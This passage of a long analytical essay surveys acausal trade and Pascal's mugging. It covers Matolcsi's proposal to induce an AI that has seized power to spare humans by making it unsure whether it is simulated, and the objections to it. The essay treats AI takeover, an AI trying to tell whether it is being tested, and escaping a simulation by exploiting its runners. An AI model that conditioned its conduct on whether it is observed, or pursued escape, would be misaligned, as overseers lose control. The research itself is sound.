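Trade is still worthwhile at tiny probabilities because marginal cost rises from almost nothing, so the first bit of help costs very little. If instead every unit of help costs 0.5, up to a maximum of one unit, a partner who certainly exists is again worth 0.5. At q = 0.6, each side still gives the full unit and gains 0.1. Below q = 0.5 they don't trade at all, and more candidates don't help, because each trade would lose on average. Gains at tiny probabilities are larger if the marginal cost starts even lower and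 then rises more steeply. If it were x³, each side would give 0.01 units at q = 10^-6 and gain about 7.5 × 10^-9, which is 15,000 times as much as in the table.

The assumption of equal division affects the size of the gains more than how they shrink as q falls. If A received two units for every one it gave, B would want to stop trading earlier. A would gain 15q²/32, slightly less than before, and B would gain only q²/8, but both gains would still be proportional to q².

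When each side is unsure that the other exists, each side's doubt limits the trade for both. If B were certain that A exists, B would gain q − q²/2, which for small q falls roughly in proportion to q. A would still gain only q²/2, because its own doubt would limit what it gives and so, on equal terms, what it gets.

A vastly richer partner doesn't help A either unless it offers better terms, because on equal terms A's own costs still hold the trade to q units. If the partner gave a million units for each one it received, A's expected gain at q = 10^-6 would be back to 1/2, with A giving one unit and the partner, if it exists, giving a million. But if the partner is as unsure of A as A is of it, it would be giving a million units for an expected millionth of a unit. That is worth doing only if help costs the partner at least 5 × 10^17 times less than the same help would cost A. LessWrong's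 entry on acausal trade makes the general point that the weaker side has to be able to do something worthwhile for the stronger.

### Deals made before anyone exists

An agent could avoid the double decrease by honouring a deal it would have accepted before knowing whether it would exist. Armstrong pictures "waiting souls", one for each utility function, who negotiate before the universe begins. He has them weight each function by the probability that its agent exists, because equal weights would count an agent that will almost certainly never exist as much as one that almost certainly will. When these probabilities are equal, each agent that comes to exist helps the other by a full unit, however small q is.

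In advance, each soul expects to gain q/2. The other agent exists with probability q and gives one unit, which the soul values whether or not its own agent exists. Its own agent exists with probability q and loses 1/2. This gain falls only in proportion to q, so a million candidates would be enough when q is 10^-6.

Once an agent exists, trading at q = 10^-6 means giving up half a unit for an expected return of a millionth of a unit. Armstrong argues that the agent has no reason to do so, because "never-existence insurance always arrives too late". Committing in advance helps in Newcomb's problem and in counterfactual mugging, but an agent can't commit to anything before it exists. Armstrong also imagines a mugger who, instead of tossing a coin, asks for money if 17 × 19 is 323. The agent could commit while it is briefly uncertain of the product, but it does better to work out the product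 first.

He allows some exceptions. If someone simulated the agents before they existed, the simulated agents would gain by agreeing, and so might an agent that can't tell whether it is one of them. An agent might also gain if a large network enforced the deal. And if every possible world is real and the agent cares about worlds in which it was never born, the deal is ordinary acausal trade.

This is largely the same disagreement as the one over counterfactual mugging. Someone who would pay the mugger without having committed in advance could also honour the older deal. But this would be very hard to carry out, because the agent needs a prior over everyone who might have existed, the other parties need roughly the same prior, and they all need some way to leave out logically impossible agents. As *Who's afraid of acausal trades* points out, choosing policies updatelessly makes good use of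 existing coordination, such as that between one person's decisions at different times. It doesn't create coordination between agents that had never thought about each other.

If a utility function counts only when its agent exists, the double decrease returns, and two agents that can't both exist have no reason to help each other. Armstrong also considers agents that join only if they expect to gain, given what they now know about possible partners. This makes the decrease worse, because agents that would have followed a joint rule at a loss drop out.

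### Obstacles in practice

Some values make trade easier than others. In Armstrong's ideal case, one agent likes staples and the other likes green objects, so both make green staples with almost no extra effort. An agent that wants as many of something as possible is also easy to help. An agent that cares about the average quality of something is much harder to help, since extra copies may do it no good or even harm. Some goals can't benefit from distant help at all. For example, if an agent wants a network in which every node knows the name of every other, nobody across a causal boundary can add a node to it.

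Agents may also want opposite things. If one wants more green in the universe and the other wants less, the most they can offer each other may be to stop working against each other's goals. If others can harm an agent from a distance, they can extort it as well as trade with it. Even agents with compatible values may disagree about what is fair. Those that accept the widest range of deals as fair can join the largest networks, but they will probably get less from each partner.

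Agents may also disagree about who exists. Agent A might expect its best partners to be agents of a certain type, while agents of that type think agents like A are rare and offer it little. Armstrong thinks this is a particular problem for unusual agents. An unusual agent knows that it exists but can't tell anyone on the other side of a causal boundary. It may take its own existence as evidence that its type is common, but only agents of the same type have that evidence.

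An unusual agent also has less reason to cooperate. Suppose many humans share the same goals and one of them gets complete control of their resources. By coincidence, this person makes decisions differently from the rest. Distant agents can't know that, so their treatment of humanity doesn't depend on what this person does, and this person loses nothing by defecting. The community can't exploit this by deliberately choosing such a person, because then the choice would no longer be a coincidence. Armstrong says there may be no acausal trade at all if every agent is unusual enough.

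Designers can also build agents that don't trade. They could have a random local event decide whether an agent switches on, and reward the agent only for the difference that switching on makes. Agents across a causal boundary can't see whether the event happened, so they offer the same deal either way, and the agent isn't rewarded for it. Each agent built this way leaves one fewer to trade with, so the remaining traders should lower q and offer less.

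### Bargaining under uncertainty

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* models the question as a more general game. Each player has a type, made up of its values and circumstances, and a belief about how likely any other player is to be of each type. Treutlein assumes that the benefits a player gets from different universes add up, so when there are many universes, nearly all of a player's benefit comes from what other players do in their own universes.

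This changes how a player should count the cost of helping. If it compromises, it should expect players of its own type elsewhere to compromise too, and it loses some of the help they would otherwise have given its values. So a compromise is worthwhile for a player if

(gain from other types' help × probability of those types) > (loss from its own type's compromise × probability of its own type).

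A player that is certain everyone else shares its type has nobody to trade with. The probabilities it assigns to other players' types can also account for doubt about whether those players reason similarly.

Treutlein applies this to two types with equal resources, each of which thinks its own type is at least as common as the other. The gains from trade depend on how quickly extra resources lose their value. If utility grows with the square root of resources, the double decrease appears, as in Armstrong's model. If it grows with the logarithm of resources, the first small share brings most of the benefit, so giving the other type a little barely lowers a player's own utility and greatly raises the other's. Treutlein takes this case from Eric Drexler, who called it "Paretotopia". Treutlein's formulas give the following gains, as a percentage of what a player would get without trade, assuming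 a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case.

| Belief that another player has the other type | Gain, square root | Gain, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9.4% |
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.7% |

Between the last two rows, the belief falls by a factor of ten, while the gain falls by a factor of more than a hundred in the square-root case and only about thirteen in the logarithmic one. The gains still shrink when the partner is less likely to exist, but the double decrease is therefore not a general law of acausal trade.

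The players also have to settle on the same deal without talking. Treutlein proves that, under fairly mild conditions, they must all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities; otherwise, some of them could do better without making anyone worse off. Oesterheld had suggested choosing weights that put everyone's utilities on a common scale, based on how much they vary. Treutlein objects that this can leave someone worse off than without a deal, and gives an example in which one player loses 1 so that the other can gain 3.

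Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. Suppose Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the number of units spent on her goal. Bob's goal has diminishing returns in each place, so he benefits if Alice spends a little on it where she is. If each spends everything on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob about 3.85. He thinks players might converge on this solution because it follows from a few simple principles that others could find too.

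In an ordinary equilibrium of this game, all players serve only their own values. To allow for cooperation, Treutlein uses dependency equilibria, an idea from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In a dependency equilibrium, players share beliefs about what everyone will do, and each player's action is the best one for it given what that action indicates about the others. Any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as an ordinary equilibrium can be a dependency equilibrium, including mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. This shows that players can consistently hold beliefs that support cooperation, but not that their choices are correlated, and Treutlein leaves open how one would find out. If the choices are independent, only the ordinary equilibrium is left.

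Under the Nash solution, some members of a large group may also do better by leaving and dealing only with each other. In one example with three players, the solution gives them about 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67. The first two could get 5 each by dealing only with each other, because the third can do little for them. The model also assumes that players start from the same prior, and Treutlein warns that the analysis might not hold if they don't.

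### Where the gains could come from

*Universes can specialize*, a post from April 2026, suggests that the largest gains from trade between distant civilisations come from comparative advantage, the principle that each party should make what it can produce while giving up the least of other goods. Universes may differ in their physical laws, and some may not contain atoms. If our universe is relatively well suited to making "diamonds" and another is relatively well suited to making what we value, each civilisation should mostly make what the other wants.

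Comparative advantage can make trade worthwhile even when one side is better at everything. Suppose A's universe can make 10 forests, 40 monuments, or any mix of the two, and B's can make 5 forests or 1 monument. A wants forests and B wants monuments. Without trade, A has 10 forests and B has 1 monument. If A uses a quarter of its resources to make monuments and B makes only forests, A gets 7.5 + 5 = 12.5 forests and B gets 10 monuments.

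If A wants forests and B wants monuments, both can gain from trade when each is certain the other exists and is better at making what the other wants. For example, if giving up a forest lets A make 4 monuments, and giving up a monument lets B make 5 forests, their combined advantage is 4 × 5 = 20. If each instead thinks the other exists with probability q, both can expect to gain only if 20 × q² > 1, which requires q to be above about 22%. For q = 10^-6, the combined advantage would have to exceed 10^12. Comparative advantage between universes could conceivably be that large, but nobody has good evidence on whether it is.

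A civilisation could, however, trade with many possible partners at once. The post suggests that it could make diamonds for whoever values them and, in return, get credit for goods made elsewhere. It might never know whether a particular diamond-lover exists, but it could be fairly confident that some do. This works only if civilisations in general honour such credit. The post acknowledges that the market is a loose analogy, and that the participants might all pursue one combined utility function instead, in which case comparative advantage may not matter.

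Competition would also limit what anyone earns. If a distant agent badly wants a particular pattern placed somewhere in our universe, many civilisations here could supply it, and they would undercut one another until the agent had to offer only enough to make up for the resources used in making it. For the same reason, a simulator that could get a planet from any of several agents wouldn't need to offer a trillion planets in exchange.

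The post reports remarks from two researchers who gave it qualified support. Anthony DiGiovanni thought people working on acausal trade already treated specialisation as the baseline. Emery Cooper found strong specialisation plausible between universes with different physical laws, but also expected that goods satisfying several values at once would be important.

One commenter pointed out that nobody can ship goods between universes, and the author agreed that the argument depends on caring about goods elsewhere. Others asked why anyone should believe these universes exist. The author declined to argue the point, but said that people who had thought about acausal cooperation tended to believe in it. One commenter replied that this was no substitute for an argument. Another suggested that most minds may end up with similar values, which would leave little to trade.

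One commenter objected, as a two-boxer would, that nothing we do changes what other universes produce, and the author replied as a one-boxer would. The commenter also argued that societies that sacrifice their own reward would be rare, because those with higher total reward are more likely to exist. This argument rests on a formula from statistical physics, and the commenter gave little reason to think that societies follow it. But if self-sacrificing societies are rare for any reason, every trader should lower its q.

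## How likely it is that a simulator exists and rewards you

In the planet offer, s is the probability that someone is simulating the agent multiplied by the probability that this simulator rewards the sacrifice. The most detailed attempt to argue that both probabilities could be high is about whether a luckier civilisation elsewhere could induce an AI that has seized power to let its makers live.

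### The proposal

Rolf Nelson's 2007 idea of bargaining through simulations appears briefly in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture". Matolcsi set out a full version in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. An unaligned AI is one whose goals are not those its makers wanted it to have. The plan has four steps:

1. Some civilisation builds a superintelligent AI that shares its values, and comes to control a large part of its universe.
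2. It spends a small fraction of its resources on simulating many societies that are about to build such an AI. In these simulations, an unaligned AI takes over.
3. If the simulated AI leaves the people on its planet alive and free, and rewrites its own code so that it will never harm them, the civilisation gives it ten real planets.
4. If the AI harms people, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before rewriting its code, the best it can expect is a server to run on.

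An unaligned AI that takes over in base reality can't rule out being in one of these simulations, so it faces the planet offer with V = 10. It has to rewrite its code before it is clever enough to tell whether it is in a simulation, and it is then free to conquer the rest of the universe.

The winners give up planets because they want people in less fortunate worlds to survive. Matolcsi admits this is a bad deal for anyone who values all planets equally, since it gives up ten planets to save one. He would accept it anyway because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

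### Counting copies and weighing worlds

Matolcsi starts by arguing that if winners run enough simulations, most AIs in this position are simulated. But in an infinite universe there may be no meaningful number of AIs to count, so it is safer to work with measure, the weight given to each kind of world.

Let w be the share of measure in worlds where a civilisation wins, and 1 − w the share in worlds where an unaligned AI takes over. Each winner runs n simulations and pays V planets to every AI that cooperates. If a simulated AI weighs as much as a real one, the probability of being in a rewarding simulation is

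s = (w × n) / (w × n + 1 − w).

With this value of s, the break-even condition for the planet offer becomes

w × n × V > 1 − w.

n × V is the total reward each winner gives out. If T is this total, the condition becomes w × T > 1 − w, so for a given total the number of simulations doesn't matter. A winner that gives a million copies ten planets each has the same influence as one that gives a single copy ten million planets. Running more simulations raises s, but on a fixed budget each copy gets less, and the two effects cancel.

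Soares, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, made much the same point in the comments on Matolcsi's post. Suppose humanity wins in one world in a billion, but runs a trillion simulations when it does. An AI that counts copies will think it a thousand times more likely that it is simulated than real. Even so, the winners couldn't persuade it to give up a universe, because they hold only a billionth of all worlds and couldn't compensate the rest even by handing over everything. Soares first thought this defeated the proposal, but he withdrew the objection when another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, pointed out that the AI is asked for only one planet. To compensate every losing world for one planet, a winner in this example has to give up about a billion planets, which a civilisation spanning many galaxies could spare.

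Matolcsi accepts that an AI that only maximises expected value won't care how the rewards are divided among simulations. He would still run many simulations, because the first AI to take over might not reason this way, and might give more weight to a high chance of being simulated than to a large reward for a single copy.

Matolcsi wants winners to give up more planets when winning is less likely, whereas in Armstrong's model each side offers less when the other is less likely to exist. The models differ because Matolcsi's winners are trading for many planets. When the chance of winning, w, is 1/1,000, there are 999 losing worlds for each winner, so the winner has to give up just over 999 planets and saves 999 in return. Each rescue still takes about one planet. Armstrong's double decrease doesn't appear as long as the winners value the last rescue as much as the first.

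All this assumes that a simulation has as much measure per copy as an ordinary world. Soares suspects that simulations have little measure compared with "raw physics". If so, winners could build physical planets, surround them with fake stars, and let life evolve there. Matolcsi finds it hard to imagine why such a planet would have less measure than Earth. But building one would take far more resources than running a computer simulation, so a civilisation that had to build one for every test would have fewer resources left for rewards.

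### How many worlds could pay

Soares's next objection is that w may be far smaller than our uncertainty suggests. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a chance quantum event splits the world into branches, each with its own share of the measure. Someone can give humanity a 20% chance of building an aligned AI without thinking that humanity succeeds in 20% of branches, because they may not know how hard the problem is. If it is too hard for us, we may fail in almost every branch that starts from the present.

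If success took 75 independent quantum events, each with even odds, w would be 2^-75, or about one in 4 × 10^22. Soares roughly calculates that the survivors would then struggle to trade for a single star for the losers, even if they traded away all their matter. He later explained that he meant 2^-75 as the threshold for obtaining a star, not as an estimate of our chances.

Matolcsi replied that there is no reason to start counting from today. A civilisation that split from ours 200 years ago might also have worried about its AIs, made a similar plan and succeeded. It only has to be similar enough to ours that his writing the proposal is evidence that someone there would carry out something like it.

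Soares argued that those who split off from us at the last minute would care most about us, but hardly any of them survive. More survive among those who split off earlier, but they care less about us in particular and have many other lost populations to think about. Matolcsi answered that they also have many branches of their own that can give resources, so what matters is the ratio of winning worlds to losing ones. That is right if they are willing to help all the losing worlds. If they care less about more distant worlds, w should include only the worlds that would help ours.

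Matolcsi and Greenblatt also argued that 2^-75, or about one in 4 × 10^22, is far too low even over fairly short periods. Quantum events influence which people are born. Suppose one AI safety researcher lowers the chance of a takeover by one in ten billion. If a single quantum event 35 years ago could decide whether such a researcher exists, then success must happen in more than 2^-75 of branches. Over ten years, quantum events might instead decide whether the researcher loses a week to illness. A week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, so a week's work lowers the chance of a takeover by about one in ten trillion, which is still billions of times more than 2^-75.

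Soares agreed that 75 such events would very likely be enough if they began fifty years ago, because they could change much of the population. His best guess was that it would take more than 75 if they began today, but he hadn't thought about it in detail. The argument from births seems strong against a figure as extreme as 2^-75. It doesn't rule out values such as one in ten billion, and whether those are high enough depends on how many resources it would take to spare humanity.

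An AI that leaves people alive may lose much more than one planet, because it can't turn the whole Earth into a factory, and that might delay its expansion into space. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year's delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of reach for ever. If alien civilisations are also expanding, he puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million. The table gives the smallest w at which the winners could make up for each loss, first if they gave everything they had, and then if they gave one part in ten million, a share Matolcsi thinks people would readily give.

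| What sparing humanity costs the AI | Smallest w if winners pay everything | Smallest w if winners pay one part in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| One star | 3 × 10^-23 | 3 × 10^-16 |
| A year's delay, no rival aliens | 2 × 10^-10 | 0.2% |
| A year's delay, rival aliens | 10^-8 | 9% |

The last figure is the same 9% as in the original planet offer, because the winners are again offering ten times what the AI would give up. At odds of one in ten billion, the winners could easily offer enough in exchange for a star, but not enough to make up for a year's delay. Matolcsi said that trading for humanity's physical survival becomes difficult at such odds. He doubts that the delay would matter much, because an AI would be wise to spend some time thinking before it launched probes it might lose control of, and it could build its factories on Mars. Oliver Habryka, another commenter, replied that a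 slower start also gives somebody else time to build a rival AI.

Some of the winners also have to be willing to give up some of their resources. Soares guessed that they would rather keep them, since one big universe might be worth more than twice as much as two small ones. Matolcsi answered that not everyone has to contribute. If the universe were divided equally among the eight billion people now alive, the shares of just 80 of them would make up one part in a hundred million. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, thought people's later selves might not feel bound by what they want now. People today hardly notice losing a tiny fraction of their money because they run out of good ways to spend it, but someone who can turn every extra star into something they value will notice the loss of each one.

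Humanity could also rely on other species. Greenblatt guessed that evolved life might end up controlling half of all resources, and he thought that even if it controlled only a thousandth, rescue would take a fairly small share of its resources. If w is a thousandth, covering a loss of one part in a hundred million takes about a hundred-thousandth of what the winners own. Soares worried that failures are correlated. If building an aligned AI is too hard for civilisations like ours in general, most of them will need rescuing, with few left to do it.

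### What a simulator has to guess

Soares also argued that an AI could be almost certain it was real, however many simulations the winners could run. Simulators have to choose which AI to simulate. Suppose there are 2^N equally plausible candidates, and an AI assigns probability p to having arisen in the ordinary way, on a branch that goes back to the Big Bang. The rival hypothesis, that simulators arose in this way and then picked exactly this AI in exactly this situation, has a probability of only about p × 2^-N for each simulation they run. With N = 100, they would need about 10^30 simulations for the two hypotheses to be equally likely. Each further yes-or-no detail they have to guess doubles that number.

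He compared this to a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box and has long since spread out. A plausible arrangement of the molecules is easy to write down, but almost no such arrangement would return to the corner if run backwards in time. Similarly, simulators can easily invent a plausible history, but it will almost never be one that physics produced.

Matolcsi replied that the AI has the same difficulty. Suppose it knows only that civilisations win half the time, and that every winner runs two simulations of a takeover. For each real AI that takes over, there are two simulated ones, so it should put the chance of being simulated at 2/3. It then learns that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared, that its makers have two eyes, and what its builder is called. Some of these details might be very unusual in base reality, but the AI can't tell which. Each fact is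 equally surprising whether the AI is real or simulated, so the probability stays at 2/3.

The simulated AI does not have to resemble any real one. Matolcsi imagined a universe with just two AIs, one real and one simulated. One wants paperclips, the other wants corkscrews, and their worlds are quite different. Each knows that if it cooperates, it will lose a planet if it is real and gain ten if it is simulated. As long as neither can tell which it is, both should cooperate.

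The two men agreed to bet $100 and let judges decide, but Soares conceded before they had settled the terms. He wrote in the comments on Matolcsi's post that part of his argument had been "straightforwardly incorrect". The simulations run on real computers in branches with plenty of measure, so they aren't spread thinly over every imaginable history. Simulators could also find a real species nearby that was about to build an unaligned AI and use that as their test. If AIs in simulations want much the same things as AIs in reality, unaligned AIs as a whole get more by accepting the deal.

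Another commenter thought Soares had given up too soon, because an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power could work out which histories physics gives rise to. It might find that its own history occurs in base reality and that no simulators ran that exact history, and conclude that it was real. Soares agreed that a superintelligence might be hard to fool for this sort of reason. Matolcsi's plan targets a young AI that can't do such calculations, and for that AI his reply seems right. The same AI might start with a high s and find it much lower after a few years of growth, so the plan requires it to rewrite its code before that happens.

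Soares still thought the simulations were an unnecessary complication. Aliens who met the AI in space could offer it a star for a stored copy of its makers, which would be ordinary trade. An AI that expected such offers would have a reason to keep a copy. He expected the result to be strange and not necessarily pleasant, because the buyers might want human minds for their own purposes.

A related claim is that simulators could bias a universal prior, an idealised prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in the computer program needed to express it. One short program might run some simple laws of physics until a civilisation appears, then output whatever that civilisation writes in a particular place as its predictions. The civilisation could write correct predictions for a long time and then a false one, chosen to make an agent that relies on the prior act as the civilisation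 wishes. This works only if the program is about as short as one that describes the agent's world directly. The program containing the civilisation has to specify where to read, much as Soares's simulators had to specify which AI to run, but the direct program also has to specify where the agent is in its universe. No computer can calculate the exact weights, so the comparison is hard to settle. The claim matters only to an agent whose beliefs come close to this ideal prior.

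### The likelier winner can run simulations too

Lucius Bushnaq objected to the proposal because an unaligned AI could use simulations too. If it won, it could simulate its own early life many times, so that its younger self would think it was probably in one of those simulations and could safely do as it liked.

Suppose humanity has a one in a thousand chance of winning and would run a million simulations if it won. That is an expected 1,000 simulations. To make its younger self 99% confident that it isn't in one of them, the AI needs to run 99 times as many in expectation, or 99,000. Because the AI wins almost every time, it only has to run about 99,000 simulations when it wins, a tenth as many as humanity would. The AI's advantage grows as humanity's chance of winning falls.

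Whether running its own simulations helps the AI depends on what it wants. If it wants as many real planets as possible, they make no difference, because they lower the probability of being in a rewarding simulation and the probability of being in base reality by the same proportion. The bet depends only on the ratio between the two, since the AI neither gains nor loses a real planet in a simulation that gives no reward. Rewarding its copies for refusing wouldn't help either, because the planets it gave them would come from its own future stock.

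The case is different for an AI that mainly wants to survive, because it could conquer the universe and then give every copy of its younger self a long and successful life. Matolcsi raised this possibility himself and said he didn't know how to reason about it. He thought such an AI would probably still spare humanity, because doing so takes few resources and improves its chances if humans are running the simulation. Soares objected that it amounts to a threat to run many copies of an AI that cares about its own experiences and treat them worse if they refuse, and that a sensible agent would ignore the threat. Matolcsi denied that it was a threat, since even the copies that refuse get a server to live on.

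Bushnaq's other argument doesn't depend on simulations. If Bob would win a fight with Alice over a pie with probability p, they may agree to divide it instead, with Bob getting a share roughly proportional to p. Bushnaq doubted that Bob could get more by promising to run simulations of Alice if he wins. The same limit follows from the condition w × T > 1 − w. A winner can't give away more than its whole universe, so it can get at most a fraction w/(1 − w) of each losing world in return. For w = 1/1,000, that is about a thousandth.

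Matolcsi accepts this limit, because one planet is far less than a thousandth of a universe. Bushnaq wasn't sure humanity's share would be enough. It might secure a billion years of survival, or only a year or an hour.

### Simulators who want opposite things

Pascal's wager is the argument that one should believe in God because the reward is infinite if he exists. An old objection is that there may be many possible gods, some of whom would reward the opposite. Simulators raise the same problem. Soares asked why they would reward an AI for being kind to its makers, when they could just as well reward it for pursuing its own goals effectively.

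Suppose the agent has probability s₁ of being run by a simulator that pays V planets for giving up the planet, and probability s₂ of being run by one that pays V planets for keeping it. If it isn't simulated, it simply loses the planet by giving it up. It should give the planet up if

(s₁ − s₂) × V > 1 − s₁ − s₂.

If V = 10 and s₁ = 20%, the agent should accept when s₂ is 5%, because the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 0.75. It should refuse when s₂ is 15%, because the left side is then 0.5 and the right side is 0.65. So the agent can be better off ignoring both offers even when they aren't equally likely.

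With V = 10^12, s₁ and s₂ must be almost equal to cancel out. If both are small, a difference of just over 10^-12 is enough to make accepting the better bet. They cancel exactly if the agent has no information about what simulators want and so must treat each wish and its opposite as equally likely. Any reason to think one more likely than the other removes that exact balance. The objection is therefore strong against modest rewards but weak against enormous ones, unless the agent has grounds to ignore such a tiny difference.

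Whether opposite offers cancel out also depends on the size of the rewards. If the simulators who want the planet kept offer twice the reward, they cancel out the others when they are half as probable. Many wishes also don't conflict, so an agent can spare a planet for one simulator and make corkscrews for another, as long as it has the resources for both.

Matolcsi thinks the AI has good reason to consider some simulators more likely than others. Hardly anybody would bother to simulate Earth at the moment when an AI takes over, and those most likely to do it are the successors of the people or AIs involved. Successors of a successful humanity would probably want the AI to be kind to humans. He published the proposal partly as evidence for the AI to find, since it shows that at least some people want to carry it out. He admits that there could be so many other kinds of simulator that a successful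 humanity would no longer stand out.

One commenter asked why an unaligned AI wouldn't run simulations of its own and reward other AIs for adopting its goals. Matolcsi answered that humans would outbid it. Some of them would give a galaxy to save Earth, whereas an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has no special reason to care about this planet. This is plausible for Earth, because few besides humans would value it so much. In the general planet offer, the planet is an ordinary one, so the agent has no such reason to expect more bids on one side than the other.

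Another commenter argued that humans should then avoid offending the "Corvid-god", the successors of crows in worlds where crows built a civilisation. Ancient relatives of crocodiles might matter even more, because if they had a 20% chance of producing such successors and humans have a much smaller one, their successors would control far more worlds than ours. Matolcsi replied that no crow 50 million years ago feared losing to the primates and wished for such a bargain, while some people who live to see the future will remember being afraid of AI. He doubted that the successors of crows would care much about their distant relatives.

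He also thinks that we are probably in a simulation, but has no clear idea what our simulators would want from us. His best guess is that they want us to follow ordinary morality, so he doesn't think the belief should change what we do. The AI in his proposal knows more about what its possible simulators want, because they have told it what they would reward.

### Whether every simulation serves trade

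Tom Davidson argues in *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* that a simulation may be used for acausal trade whatever the reason somebody runs it. He says a trader would want to study our period because it comes shortly before civilisations can make binding deals. Any simulation of it would show who ends up in power, what they value and whether they want to trade. Somebody who ran one for entertainment could sell this information to neighbours who do trade, and those neighbours would then need fewer simulations of their own.

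Several commenters doubted this. One pointed out that people produce information useful to others far more often than they sell it. Another noted that somebody might run a simulation late in a universe's life, when there was little left to trade or everybody had already settled their deals. A third thought that entertainers might run an event ten times and keep the most exciting version, from which a trader would learn less about how such events usually turn out.

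One commenter also questioned whether civilisations trade like this at all, saying that nobody could be very sure of it without a decision theory free of serious flaws. There are also too many civilisations to simulate them all, so traders would have to rely on samples, and each would be tempted to accept help from civilisations that hadn't simulated it and give nothing back. Davidson replied that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each is simulated a million times on average. Each could then reward only those it saw rewarding others. He acknowledged that whether civilisations could reach such an arrangement was an open question.

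Even if he is right, s need not be much higher. A trader who buys the records of a simulation may use them only to learn what civilisations like ours tend to do, without rewarding the agent inside. The agent's choice could still matter to others like it, but only to the extent that traders would have treated them differently had it chosen otherwise. The agent would also need to know which choice the traders wanted. Davidson's argument gives it some reason to think that somebody is interested in its values and its willingness to trade, but no reason to think that anybody wants it to give up a planet.

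## Why vast possible gains take over an expected-value calculation

In Matolcsi's proposal, a simulator can't offer more than its own universe contains, which limits its influence. Simulators in a universe with far more resources could offer far more. Wei Dai considers this possibility in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), whose title refers to the enormous resources humanity would waste by never using them.

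Dai starts from the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists. If so, many universes probably contain simulations of ours, and some of those universes have far more computing power than ours ever will. Our descendants might escape from such a simulation by exploiting a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of whoever runs it. The simulators might also let them out from altruism, or because they want somebody to talk to. We might also influence a universe without being simulated in it. For example, a universe might contain a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any program will ever stop, and the answers to some of its owners' questions might depend on what we decide.

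Suppose one of these universes could hold 10^30 times as much of what we value as ours can. Anyone who simply adds up value would then choose a 10^-29 chance of deciding what happens there over a guarantee of the best possible future here.

Dai suggests that a superintelligence descended from us could spend part of our universe's resources looking for richer universes and ways to influence them. He isn't sure whether this is a form of Pascal's mugging. He thinks a solution to the mugging might also show that we shouldn't try to leave our simulation, but he doesn't find the analogy close enough to consider this very likely. He also isn't recommending anything equivalent to paying the mugger. He wants humanity to get into a position to find out what it should do, and he worries that a philosophical mistake on the way, which no experiment would reveal, could waste more value than our universe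 can hold.

Getting better at philosophy takes few resources and is useful for other reasons, but it doesn't change the expected-value calculation. If value has no upper limit, the same reasoning could later lead our descendants to devote nearly everything they have to the search.

### Two muggings

Yudkowsky's original case, in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), is a threat. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers, in which each extra arrow repeats the operation before it:

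- 3^3 is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- 3^^3 is 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3^^^3 is 3^^(3^^3), a tower of exponents with more than seven trillion 3s in it.
- 3^^^^3 is 3^^^(3^^^3), which repeats the step that produced that tower 3^^^3 − 1 times.

Even the third number has far more decimal digits than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could write it out in full.

Bostrom's 2009 version is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun has to bargain with Blaise Pascal for Pascal's wallet. Pascal puts no upper limit on the total value of happy days of life, and he counts 2,000 as twice as good as 1,000. His wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to him. The mugger first promises to return the next day with more money. Pascal thinks there may be a one in a thousand chance of getting 100 livres back, but a much smaller chance of getting 20,000, since the mugger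 probably doesn't have that much.

The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16) chance that the mugger has them and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days. Pascal calculates that the offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation and that losing his wallet would take away only one, so he hands it over.

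When the offer was money, Pascal protected himself by trusting larger promises less. His mistake, if he made one, was assigning the same probability to every promise the magician might make, before hearing how large it was. A natural remedy is to let the probability fall at least as fast as the promise grows.

### Why the probability can't keep up

The universal prior doesn't do this. It gives a hypothesis whose shortest program takes K bits a weight of about 2^-K, so twenty extra bits make the hypothesis about a million times less likely. It penalises only the program's length, not its running time or memory use, and a very short program can describe a very large number.

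Yudkowsky considers payoffs of different sizes in a later post, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). The mugger is a "Matrix Lord" who runs our world as a simulation and offers to save lives for five dollars. If he offers to save 10^100 lives, the prior probability that he can do so is small enough to offset the number of lives. A program that specified him, his universe and his reasons for making the offer would probably take more than 332 bits, which puts its prior probability below 2^-332, or about 10^-100.

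If the Matrix Lord offers 10^(10^100) lives, a googolplex, the hypothesis would have to take more than 10^100 bits to describe for its improbability to cancel the promise. But a googolplex takes only a few words to describe. Suppose describing the Matrix Lord takes 1,000 bits and describing the number takes another 100. The prior is then about 10^-331, and multiplying a googolplex by it removes only 331 of the 10^100 zeros.

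Yudkowsky therefore thinks that Bostrom's example uses too small a number. He would readily give a random stranger less than a 10^-18 chance of being a Matrix Lord, which is enough to refuse 10^18 happy days. Similarly, the agent should refuse the planet offer with V = 10^12 if the rewarding simulator takes over about 40 more bits to specify than base reality, because s is then below 10^-12. The prior fails completely only when V grows much faster than the length of its description.

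The agent can then face the same problem without a mugger, because it can think of the hypothesis itself, along with hypotheses in which other acts save or kill as many people. As with opposed simulators, these hypotheses cancel out only if they balance exactly, and the slightest difference between them outweighs everything else the agent cares about.

### When the sum has no answer

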